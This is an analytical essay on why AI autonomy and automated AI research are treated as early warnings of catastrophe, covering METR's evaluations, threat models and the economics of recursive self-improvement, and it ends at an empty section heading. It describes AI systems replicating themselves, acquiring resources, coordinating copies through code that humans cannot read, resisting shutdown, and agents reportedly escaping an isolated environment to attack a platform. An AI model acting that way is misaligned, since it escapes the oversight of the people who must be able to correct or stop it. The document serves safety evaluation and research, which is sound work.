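# General autonomy and AI research automation as early indicators of catastrophic AI risk

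## The claim and the terms it uses

General autonomy and AI research automation are two abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that some safety researchers treat as early warnings of catastrophe. General autonomy is the ability to complete long, varied tasks on a computer without a human doing or directing the steps. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems, from helping with code to fully replacing human researchers. Neither is a catastrophe in itself, but the researchers who track them, especially at the evaluation nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), hold that most ways AI could lead to disaster involve one or both abilities. They therefore consider a rise in either bad news, even when nobody can predict which disaster might follow.

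Other evaluators test for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Those tests give more precise results about a narrower range of risks, and they depend on someone identifying the right harm beforehand. Few people can design and run good tests, so it matters what they measure first. That choice affects what a company checks before it releases a model and which results lead it to slow down or add safeguards.

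### Threat models and capability evaluations

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. In one simple threat model, a person without scientific training asks a chatbot how to make a poison gas, the chatbot corrects each mistake they make, and the person releases the gas in a railway station. In another, an AI system breaks into a company's accounts, uses the money to rent servers, and runs copies of itself on them. The first requires an AI that can coach a beginner, while the second requires one that can carry out a plan by itself.

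A capability evaluation tests whether a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) can do something that a threat model requires. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, METR founder Beth Barnes said this purpose separates an evaluation from an ordinary benchmark, which often measures an abstract skill without considering a particular danger. She said evaluators begin with the harm, list the activities it would involve, and turn each activity into a task that a computer can run and score repeatedly. In the server story, one activity might be paying a criminal group for computing power while a government tries to prevent it. Evaluators can't let a model do that, so they use a lawful imitation, which is less realistic. The most faithful test might also be a project that takes several weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars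 to run. Evaluators then replace it with shorter, cheaper tasks, and each replacement can make the test less representative of the original danger.

Others besides METR work this way. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts with threat modelling and derives the design of the test from it, using cybersecurity as its example.

A domain-specific evaluation tests for one kind of harm. Many measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. An experimenter might give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory procedure, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests of a relevant capability that evaluators could in principle run and use for major decisions. In one of its examples, a model guides an amateur all the way through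 a safe task as difficult as the dangerous one. Most existing tests were much easier, so although it was reassuring when a model failed them, passing did not show that it was dangerous. Results matter most near a threshold, a capability level at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model.

All of this assumes that the test shows what the model can do. Elicitation means prompting, training and equipping a model so that a test shows its full ability. A model that fails a programming task in one attempt may pass once it can run its code, read the error messages and try again. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise among the factors that substantially change performance. METR (2024) warned that evaluators can easily get a misleading result without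 deliberate work on elicitation, and that even after some effort they may not know whether the model could do much better under other conditions.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and help the model so much that its score reflects their work more than its ability. Barnes told Filan that her remedy is to develop the prompts and tools on one set of tasks and score the model on a separate set. With 50 tasks, for instance, evaluators could tune on 10 and test on the other 40.

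### Loss of control and rapid takeoff

Loss of control is one of two outcomes that recur in the arguments for watching autonomy and research automation. It means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. If the copies in the server story spread across several countries and earned enough to pay their own bills, and the company that built the system could not switch them all off, control would be lost even if nobody had been harmed yet. METR regards this as a danger chiefly with systems that are broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and it thinks this could happen without anybody intending it.

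Rapid takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superior AI within months or a few years. For example, a company's systems might match its own engineers one March and outperform every living scientist and strategist by the next. A safety rule that took two years to negotiate would then be designed for obsolete systems. Rapid takeoff and loss of control could each happen without the other, but faster improvement leaves people less time to notice and fix mistakes.

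### The two indicators

METR is concerned with general autonomy, the ability of an AI agent (a model equipped with tools that let it act) to take on an unfamiliar project and work through setbacks on its own. The word "general" excludes systems that can do only one thing. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and very skilled, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could not rent a server, hire a lawyer or rewrite its own software. METR's main measure of general autonomy is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

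AI research automation comes in degrees, and different measures of it can give different results. One measure is the share of the work that AI systems do. Another is the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. If one year now brings as much progress as three years did in the earlier period, the factor is three. A laboratory could have AI systems do nearly all its programming and still have a factor close to one, because its human and AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed number of chips.

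Specialists disagree about whether research automation is itself a threat model. Barnes told Filan that she thinks "this is a type error, it's not really a threat model". Faster research harms nobody until it produces something else, and she would use it to decide how early a developer must stop before a truly dangerous ability arrives. She added that colleagues at METR saw it somewhat differently and that her point was a little pedantic. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) treats the automation of companies' internal research as a leading threat model for loss of control. Much of the disagreement is about whether the resulting harm is included. Apollo Research describes a sequence that starts with automated research and ends with people losing control, which is a threat model by anyone's definition, while the speed of research measured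 alone is an indicator.

### From ARC Evals to METR

Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022, according to Business Standard. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its first tests concerned autonomy. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could replicate autonomously and acquire resources. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tests. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023) gave more information about this work and a parallel evaluation of Anthropic's Claude.

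GPT-4 could not do the task. Barnes described to Filan how the team tried to make that finding robust without the access it wanted. A human acted as the web browser, describing pages and pressing buttons at the model's request, because the team expected proper browsing tools to arrive soon. The testers also corrected errors that they thought further training would remove. The model still failed at a later step, which suggested that it was far from having the ability and needed more than one fix. The result is only a soft upper limit on what the model could do, as Barnes acknowledged when discussing the lack of fine-tuning.

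The team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), named the ability autonomous replication and adaptation. This ability covers acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and coping with new challenges. The agents in the study completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks. The accompanying announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, described the work as a pilot study and the team's purpose as giving early warnings of models with dangerous capabilities.

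In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would become an independent organisation, and it took the name METR. Research automation became a main focus of its work soon afterwards. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said the group was thinking a lot about AI research and was building tasks that would take an engineer at a leading laboratory a day or a few days. Chris Painter, METR's policy director at the time, likewise wrote in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that its evaluations focused on agents, autonomy and the automation of AI research.

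In late 2026, METR describes its work with a different emphasis, saying that it studies the most advanced agents "to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them". It says its research has historically focused on what agents can do, and that it has more recently looked for ways to assess whether agents might take actions no human intended and whether people could detect and contain those actions. An incident earlier in 2026 gave it a new reason to do so. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and mounted a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that METR investigated the episode with Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

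### Three propositions and two readings

The case for the two indicators combines three propositions. Its defenders often treat them as a single claim, but any of them could be false even if the other two were true.

The ordering proposition is that general autonomy comes before most catastrophes. In Barnes's version, a system that can act freely and gather resources needs less skill to do great damage than a tightly constrained system. The proposition would be false if the poison story came true first, because in that story a person provides the persistence and physical work and the AI only gives advice. Even if the proposition is true, it could be of little use if the warning time, the time between an indicator's alarm and the arrival of the danger, is short. A week would leave time to do very little. Barnes put some value even on a late alarm, because harm need not follow as soon as a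 model becomes capable of it.

The multiplication proposition is that AI research automation makes every other danger arrive sooner. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that automated development could speed up improvement in catastrophic capabilities, including those for weapons and cyberattacks, and that governments could then recognise the threat too late to prepare. A thief who obtained a model that can automate AI research could also use it to develop further dangerous capabilities. The proposition would be false if a shortage of chips kept automated laboratories progressing at about the old pace. Autonomous agents might still come before most catastrophes in that case, but they would arrive later.

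The economy proposition is that one general test covers many routes to harm. Barnes, who founded METR, gave this as a reason for its choice of work. Filan suggested a practical reason, that a good test needs both experts in the dangerous subject and experts in getting models to perform, and for AI research these are the same people. The proposition would be false if general scores were poor predictors of specific dangers. For example, a model might handle week-long software projects but be useless in a biology laboratory, or the reverse. In 2024 Barnes regarded this as an open question and wanted someone to check how closely results on tasks designed for one threat model correlate with results on tasks designed for another.

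"Threat-model-agnostic" is a convenient description of an indicator that warns of danger without assuming which threat model will come true. The term is not METR's, and the nearest wording in its 2024 guidance, "model-agnostic evaluations", refers to the AI model under test. The description fits the breadth of METR's result but not its method, which works backwards from threat models at every step. Evaluators choose autonomy as an indicator because they think through particular disasters and find that many require it. If they have thought of the wrong disasters, their choice of indicator will reflect that mistake.

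How much the three propositions must establish depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. On a strong reading, the two indicators are enough, so a developer whose model scores low on both can skip tests for particular harms. On a weak reading, the two indicators take priority, but domain-specific evaluations continue alongside them. Barnes holds the weak reading. She told Filan that METR did little work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because other groups had more of the expertise, and that those groups should definitely do that work. She worried that they would do it with poor elicitation and report that a model could not help when they had barely tried to make it help. The strong reading is still worth examining because an evaluator with a small budget or a legislator who wants a single number could easily act as though it were true.

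The readings also differ in what would count against them. A single model that gave novices large uplift towards a weapon but scored low on both autonomy and AI research would refute the strong reading. The weak reading is a judgement about where the next month of testing is best spent, so it could still be right if it missed one such danger, but not if it missed many.

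## Why autonomy is said to come before catastrophe

The claim that general autonomy comes before most catastrophes rests largely on an argument Barnes made to Filan in 2024. Filan had asked whether autonomous replication was a separate concern from machine-learning research, and Barnes answered by explaining how METR decides which dangers to look for.

Barnes asks how AI models could first or most easily do great damage, before they are far better than people at any one thing. She mentions a model that could build destructive nanotechnology, but a model that far beyond human ability would probably have become dangerous in some simpler way long before, so nanotechnology is a poor place to look for the first signs. She is explicit that she does not mean the most likely way, or the one that accounts for most of the risk. Watching for the first way gives the earliest warning, even though most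 of the damage may come in other ways.

Barnes did not set the argument out in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Models have some advantages over people that require no superhuman skill. They work fast, they can run in very many copies, and those copies may sit on computers in so many places that nobody can easily switch them all off.
2. A model that can gather money and computing power, keep notes and communicate with its copies can do more damage than an equally skilled model that cannot.
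3. As models become more skilled, one that has these advantages will therefore become dangerous before one that lacks them.
4. The first dangerous models will probably be ones that act on their own, so evaluators should test for that ability.

### Money, notes and copies

The claim that the freer model becomes dangerous first is close to a truism. A model with a bank account can always leave the money alone, so the account cannot reduce what the model is able to do, and the same is true of notes and messages between copies. How much these resources add is much less obvious. If they add very little, a free model and a confined one become dangerous at almost the same time, and a test that detects the free one gives no early warning.

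Barnes expects them to add a lot because a terrorist group or a rogue state cannot easily recruit large numbers of clever specialists for a destructive project. She told Filan that she was unsure how much of the world's safety depends on this difficulty. AI could remove it even if no single copy were better than an ordinary expert. The size of a group's workforce would then depend on how much computing power it had or could steal, and copies running on stolen computers could steal more computers to run more copies.

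Beth Barnes returned to the subject in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. The episode's announcement, *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, dates the recording to 17 February 2025, so the models she discusses as current are now well out of date. She strengthened the labour argument by noting that when METR compares a model with people, it is in effect comparing it with the best available specialist for each task, because one model covers all the specialisms. A group that obtained a single good model would have the skills of both a programmer and an accountant.

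The claim that autonomy comes before catastrophe is still a conjecture, and it is more convincing for some harms than for others. Fraud, hacking and propaganda are mostly computer work, so a thousand software agents would help a great deal. Growing a pathogen also requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so a group with a thousand agents might still have to wait for the one member who can use the equipment.

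Barnes also illustrated the size of the difference for Filan with invented numbers. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of capability, a model needs 6 points to carry out an elaborate scheme against its operators and 5 to do a large amount of useful safety research. Suppose also that monitoring and restrictions lower a model's capability by 2 points from what it would be in the best conditions. Under restrictions, the model then needs 8 points to carry out the scheme, 3 more than it needs to become useful for research. If restrictions had no effect, the gap would be only 1 point. On this view, the difference between free and confined models is partly good news, because developers can use it to get valuable work out of a model they do not yet trust.

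### The persuasion example

Filan raised a narrower danger, an AI system that persuades people of falsehoods. Barnes doubted that a model could do a lot of harm by persuasion before it could make plans, accumulate resources and learn from the experience of its copies.

In 2024, chatbots worked roughly like many copies of a model, each talking to a different person, with no contact between them. If a thousand such copies tried to turn the public against an election result, each would have to devise the plan itself, guess what the other 999 were doing, and win over its own listener without learning from the others' failures. Barnes said that a model in this position would need enough strategic sense to act reasonably without contact and would also have to be "insanely good at persuasion".

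The copies can achieve more by sharing what they learn, even if no copy becomes more persuasive. Suppose they have twenty possible messages and only one works on this audience. Copies that choose at random and never compare results will use the right message in about 50 of every thousand conversations. If they compare results, only one copy has to find the right message before all thousand can use it, and the campaign then works about twenty times as often. The copies can also act in sequence, for instance by raising money one month and buying advertisements the next, while isolated copies have to do everything at once and get it right the first time.

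Barnes mentioned two other ways that seemingly isolated copies of a model might coordinate. In the first, the model is merely very good at persuasion, and each copy works out what identical copies would do and plays its part without receiving any message, which would take extremely sophisticated reasoning. In the second, people have trained models to write in an internal code that humans cannot read, and the copies leave one another notes in it. Operators may believe that these copies are isolated when they are not, so whether a model is confined can depend on whether anyone can read what it writes. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that models still did most of their difficult reasoning in readable English, but that further training could push them away from it.

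One weakness of the example is that a person could do the coordinating. A campaign manager with a spreadsheet could compare the results from a thousand isolated copies and pass on the winning message. Coordination does lower the skill that each copy needs, as Barnes argues, but it does so whether the model or a person provides it.

### A person can start it

A model can act autonomously on a goal that people give it. In an example Barnes gave Filan, a small group with no interest in caution gets hold of a model and tells it to take over all the computing power it can. The model counts as autonomous here because the group's money and skill no longer limit what happens next, and because arresting the group might not stop the model. A test of autonomy is therefore relevant to human misuse in which the model does the skilled work, as well as to loss of control.

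In 2025 Barnes developed this point by comparing AI with weapons. She told 80,000 Hours that a country's nuclear capacity is roughly proportional to the power it already has, and that nuclear material is hard to steal because it is bulky. Autonomous AI can copy itself and spread, so the harm it does need not be proportional to the power its owner already had, and she thought it was closer to a biological weapon in that respect. AI is also easier to steal because it is only data, and she believed no AI company's security was then good enough to keep out state hackers.

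The risk of theft is also a reason to test what a completely unconfined model could do, even though responsible developers do not hand a model a bank account and stop watching it. Barnes argued that a thief or a malicious employee can strip out the developer's safeguards, train the model further on dangerous material, and attach better tools. Evaluators should therefore measure the most that someone could cheaply get out of a model, including abilities that the public version refuses to use. If the model cannot do great damage even in those conditions, the developer has good reason to trust the more restricted version that it sells. Barnes told Filan that people knew the models of 2024 were safe because those models could do nothing very bad even if they tried.

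Barnes also suggested reducing the danger by making models less able to act autonomously. A model needs to know a good deal about the world to act freely in it, so developers could try to leave everything about computer security and all events after 2010 out of its training. The result might be a model that wrote excellent code in the laboratory but was helpless outside it. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing her for 80,000 Hours, objected that a capable model could infer much of what was missing. Barnes agreed that the measure was not very robust, but offered it as a way to reduce a large risk somewhat.

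### When other tests stop reassuring

Barnes had another reason for testing autonomy early, which applies even if autonomous models do not cause the first major damage. An evaluator who reports that a model cannot design a biological weapon has tried only a limited number of prompts, tools and training methods. A model that could obtain billions of dollars and run many copies of itself could try far more of them on itself, check the results, and might find one that lets it design the weapon. Barnes told Filan that once a model can do this, evaluations can no longer provide much safety, because a negative result on one danger no longer rules that danger out.

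This is a good reason to distrust old test results once a model becomes highly autonomous. But people can also put more work into a model than an evaluator did. A government that stole a model could assign hundreds of engineers to it long before the model could do the same work alone, and the evaluator's negative result would be unreliable for the same reason. A low autonomy score therefore doesn't make the other test results reliable against a rich and skilled adversary. It mainly offers some assurance that the model will not do the adversary's work by itself.

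### Autonomy as a common cause

Safety engineers who work on aircraft, cars and hospital equipment have terms for a single condition that leads to many failures. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) applies these terms to general-purpose AI. It distinguishes the upstream study of what a model can do from the downstream study of a system where people use it.

A common cause failure occurs when one event, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, makes several parts of a system fail at nearly the same time. McDermid and colleagues examined an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which listed four areas of risk: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. They described machine-learning research and development as a potential common cause of danger in the other three areas. The framework defined autonomy as a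 model acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, and they described this as a potential common cause of many other harms.

That supports part of METR's case, but a common cause need not be the only cause. A flood gauge is useful at a power station because a flood can knock out the pumps and the backup generator together, but a pump can also wear out in dry weather. Similarly, someone can accept everything that McDermid and colleagues say about autonomy and still expect the first catastrophe to happen without it.

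They also point out that autonomy may do no harm. An autonomous system might produce pictures of cats or search for biological markers of cancer. They conclude that nobody can assess the risk or benefit of autonomy without knowing the application. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it has to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

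Barnes's approach is hard to reconcile with that advice, because she wants to test the model without knowing where anyone will use it. She reasons that a stolen model could end up being used anywhere. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty even for simple components. One of them advised on an electric motor that designers might fit at each wheel of a car or only at the rear, and analysing every possible use was harder than analysing one actual car. An autonomous model has an endless list of possible uses. A worst-case test is a reasonable response, but it only sets an upper limit on the harm and doesn't estimate how much to expect, which could be far less.

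Common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way because they share a design, count slightly against Barnes's picture of a large AI workforce. The York authors raise the problem for safety cases that rely on one AI system's assessment of another, since two models with the same training data are likely to have similar limitations. The point applies more strongly to exact copies. Unlike a thousand human experts, who would make different mistakes, a thousand copies might all fall for the same trick, and defenders who discovered it could use it on all of them.

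### Necessary, sufficient and first

Autonomy would be necessary for catastrophe if no catastrophe could happen without it, and sufficient if catastrophe followed whenever a model had it. It would come first if autonomous models could do great damage at a lower level of skill than any other combination of AI and people would need.

Autonomy can be an early warning of catastrophe even though it isn't enough to cause one. OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face for several days in 2026, and no catastrophe followed. Treating autonomy as a warning will therefore produce false alarms, and how much they matter depends on how people respond. Running more tests each time a model becomes more autonomous is reasonable, but stopping development each time is much harder to justify.

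Autonomy can serve as a warning of catastrophe without being necessary for it, as long as it comes first. A flood gauge in the lowest street works because water reaches that street first, even though the water there doesn't cause the flooding farther up. Similarly, if autonomous models really are the earliest route to great damage, a model that is nowhere near autonomous is not yet dangerous by any other route. The warning would fail if a model could become dangerous by some other route before it was close to autonomous.

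Barnes's argument supports the claim that a model acting freely needs no more skill to do great damage than a closely confined model does. For a low autonomy score to be reassuring in general, the freely acting model must also need no more skill than a model that a capable person uses as a tool to do such damage. Her argument gives no reason to believe this second claim.

If anything, her reasoning counts against it. Money and notes lower the skill a model needs, and so does a skilled accomplice, who can do the parts the model fails at, notice its mistakes and work in a laboratory. With *F* at 6 and *C* at 8, *T* could easily be 4. Barnes excludes this possibility by asking when the damage stops depending on particular humans. When a microbiologist uses a chatbot to get past one obstacle, the damage still depends on her.

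A defender of the argument could reply that such people are rare and hardly any of them want to kill anyone, so the damage stays limited until a model can replace them. That reply is fair for crimes whose scale depends on how many people take part, but weak for a pathogen, which keeps spreading without further help from the person who released it. One willing expert might therefore be enough. Barnes compared autonomous AI with a biological weapon because of this same property. Finding out whether *T* is lower than *F* requires experiments with human users, which tests of the model working alone cannot replace.

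A smaller problem is that Barnes's argument is about models that already have money, servers and contact with their copies, while a test of autonomous replication measures whether a model can acquire them. A wealthy group could provide these resources to a model that can't rent a server itself, and the danger would then arrive before the model passed the test. Tests built from long computer tasks are less exposed to this problem, because the evaluators supply the computer and test only whether the model can do the work.

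In 2025, Barnes told 80,000 Hours that automating AI research was "approximately sufficient and approximately necessary" for really dangerous things to happen. She considered it approximately sufficient because AI could quickly reach levels of capability for which nobody had prepared. She considered it approximately necessary because the first very dangerous models would probably lack some of the abilities needed to take over, but could obtain computing power and improve themselves until they had the rest. Wiblin gave the example of a model with eight of the ten abilities it needed. This is a plausible account of which models will become dangerous first, and autonomy matters in it because a model needs computers before it can train anything on them. But it doesn't show that automating AI research is even approximately necessary, since the developer's engineers might add the two missing abilities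 in the ordinary course of their work.

Even if autonomy does come first, the warning time may be short. Barnes suggested to Filan that evaluators could lengthen it by starting with the hardest test they were confident a model would pass before it became dangerous, and replacing it with a harder one as they learned more. They could also make a test easier by giving the model hints, breaking the task into pieces, allowing it an unrealistically large amount of computing power or letting a person help. The model should pass the easier version some time before it can do the whole task unaided, and that interval is the warning time. If the helper is a specialist and the evaluators count what the pair achieve together, the test also begins to measure *T*, an advantage Barnes did not mention.

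## How automated AI research would bring other dangers sooner

How much time a warning gives depends on how fast AI is improving. Evaluators who find that a model is one year of progress away from some danger have a year to prepare only if progress continues at its present pace. The multiplication proposition holds that AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress, and that every other danger would therefore arrive sooner. It could be wrong because automation might speed up progress only slightly, or only in abilities that have little to do with the danger in question.

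### The feedback loop

AI developers improve their models by using more chips and by finding better algorithms and training methods. Software efficiency measures the gain from better methods, and it doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. As one simple measure of its growth, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

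AI systems that do research can raise software efficiency further. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which can look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each gain takes more work than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

This balance is measured by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all research so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, doubling it raises efficiency by only half a doubling, or about 41%.

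Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research those chips can do in a month. Let *S* be software efficiency and *E* be cumulative research effort, with units chosen so that *S* = *E*ʳ. Each month the AI systems add research proportional to *S*, so *E* grows by a fraction proportional to *E*ʳ/*E*, or *E*ʳ⁻¹. In percentage terms, software efficiency grows *r* times as fast as *E*. Since *E* always rises, the growth rate of software efficiency rises if *r* is above 1, stays the same if *r* is 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

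The table gives the length of successive doublings of software efficiency if the first one takes 12 months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When *r* is 2, total effort has to grow by only 41% for each doubling of efficiency, while the workforce doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 71% as long as the one before.

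Taken literally, the bottom row implies infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each loop takes also shrinks rapidly towards zero. A developer that needs three months to train and check each new model can't complete the loop in a week, however good its researchers are. But growth could still be faster than exponential, and a few quick doublings might be enough to outpace the people building safeguards.

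### Estimates of r

If progress has been steady for some years, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both on a logarithmic scale. Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR call this ratio the return to research and development (R&D). They use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the number of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the economists assume that research effort triples too. These figures put *r* at 1, on the boundary.

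Small changes in the data would move it to either side. The paper lists other estimates of how much software efficiency improves each year, including 2.5 times (for the first stage of training alone), 3.5 times and 10 times. With the same figure for research effort, these would make *r* about 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. Research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work already accounts for much of the total effort, *r* is lower than the calculation suggests.

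The earlier *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) was more favourable to acceleration, concluding from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The newer estimates are compatible with both that conclusion and its opposite.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The simple condition on *r* applies after full automation, but people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the present loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in human staff or chips.

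Whether AI research can sustain its own pace depends on how much a better model adds to research effort. The economists measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume software efficiency triples each year, which raises a model's score by about seven points. If each point added about 15% to research effort, seven points would nearly triple it, which would be about enough to triple software efficiency again the following year without any new staff or chips. Below that threshold of 15% per point, progress slows unless the developer keeps adding people and hardware.

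The gain so far appears to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

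This is weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun. The 9% is an average. If the last eight of the sixteen points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The economists expect the gain per point to be rising because they think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the threshold is about 7%, which is below even the average gain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calculation very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

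On 28 September 2026, thirteen days after the date on the economists' paper, a group of prominent researchers published a more urgent warning, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. By an intelligence explosion they mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. But they acknowledge that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow the explosion or prevent it, according to InfoCom's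 *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on Axios.

The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests, because the economists estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, while Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors ask what could happen once AI does nearly all the research. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself now could become strong enough later, and the change might be hard to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists describe an infection. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A developer's number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and rapid progress could also have another cause while the number was still below 1. A measured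 acceleration factor is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the loop sustains itself.

### Bottlenecks

Millions of extra AI researchers would help much less if they all had to share the same chips for their experiments. A ten-week project might involve six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of waiting for experiments to finish. AI systems that did the thinking and programming instantly would cut the project to four weeks, making it 2.5 times as fast. Only more chips, or researchers clever enough to need fewer experiments, could shorten it further.

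Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024, while the final training of models used 10%. Nobody knows how far good researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine economists, had tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

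Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. One study in the economists' review found that algorithmic progress was faster in large training runs than in small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough chips to exploit it, so a developer with a fixed supply would eventually stop making progress, no matter how many algorithms its automated researchers discovered. But developers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because they expected to own them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms suited to the computers they already had.

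A third possibility is a growth spurt, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training that it is good at until there is little left to improve in them. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no programmer can more than double its speed. The Decoder describes an experiment by METR on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants had made the training 33 times faster. METR then had six AI models try to improve a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. Contestants had already made the easy gains, but leading developers have also been optimising their own software for years.

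These bottlenecks could ease as AI learns to do the tasks that cause them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes this argument about the economy as a whole. If some tasks still need people, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, but automating new tasks quickly enough can offset this. The article adds that when the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, the effects may take many decades to appear. The economists in the METR note did not find overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck. Automated research therefore seems likely to cause some acceleration, but whether that acceleration would sustain itself for long is an open question.

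### Safeguards that come too late

Even a modest acceleration could bring a danger before the safeguards against it are ready. Suppose a danger is twelve months away at the current pace of progress, and the safeguards take nine months to build. A developer that starts today finishes three months early. If the pace doubles, the danger is six months away and the safeguards are three months late. An acceleration factor of 1.33 would eliminate the margin, because twelve months of progress would then take nine.

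AI might help to build the safeguards too. If half of the nine months is programming, and AI halves that time, the safeguards would be ready in six and three-quarter months. They would still be about three weeks late, because hiring staff, installing equipment and getting official approval would take as long as before.

Dangers differ in how much they depend on AI. If a danger is twelve months away, and eight of those months are AI progress while the other four are laboratory work that must be done by hand afterwards, doubling the pace of AI brings the danger forward to eight months away rather than six. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI could improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as improving algorithms, programming and mathematics, but slowly at messier work. This narrow acceleration would probably bring cyberattacks forward much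 more than attacks with pathogens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a broader acceleration, in which AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Without such a broad acceleration, the claim that automated research would bring every other danger forward is too strong.

The twelve-month example also helps explain Barnes's "type error" remark, that automated AI research is not really a threat model. She told Filan that it is part of making sure developers have enough buffer, the safety margin between the level of ability at which they act and the level that could do harm. One kind of buffer has to cover the progress a large training run might bring, which a developer wants to know about before committing the money. Another has to cover what people may later get out of an existing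 model.

Both buffers are measured in ability, but safeguards take time to build, so the buffer needed depends on how fast AI progresses. If models gain ten points a year on some scale and the safeguards take nine months, the alarm has to go off at least 7.5 points before the danger. If progress is twice as fast, it has to go off at least 15 points before the same danger.

### Automated laboratories and stolen models

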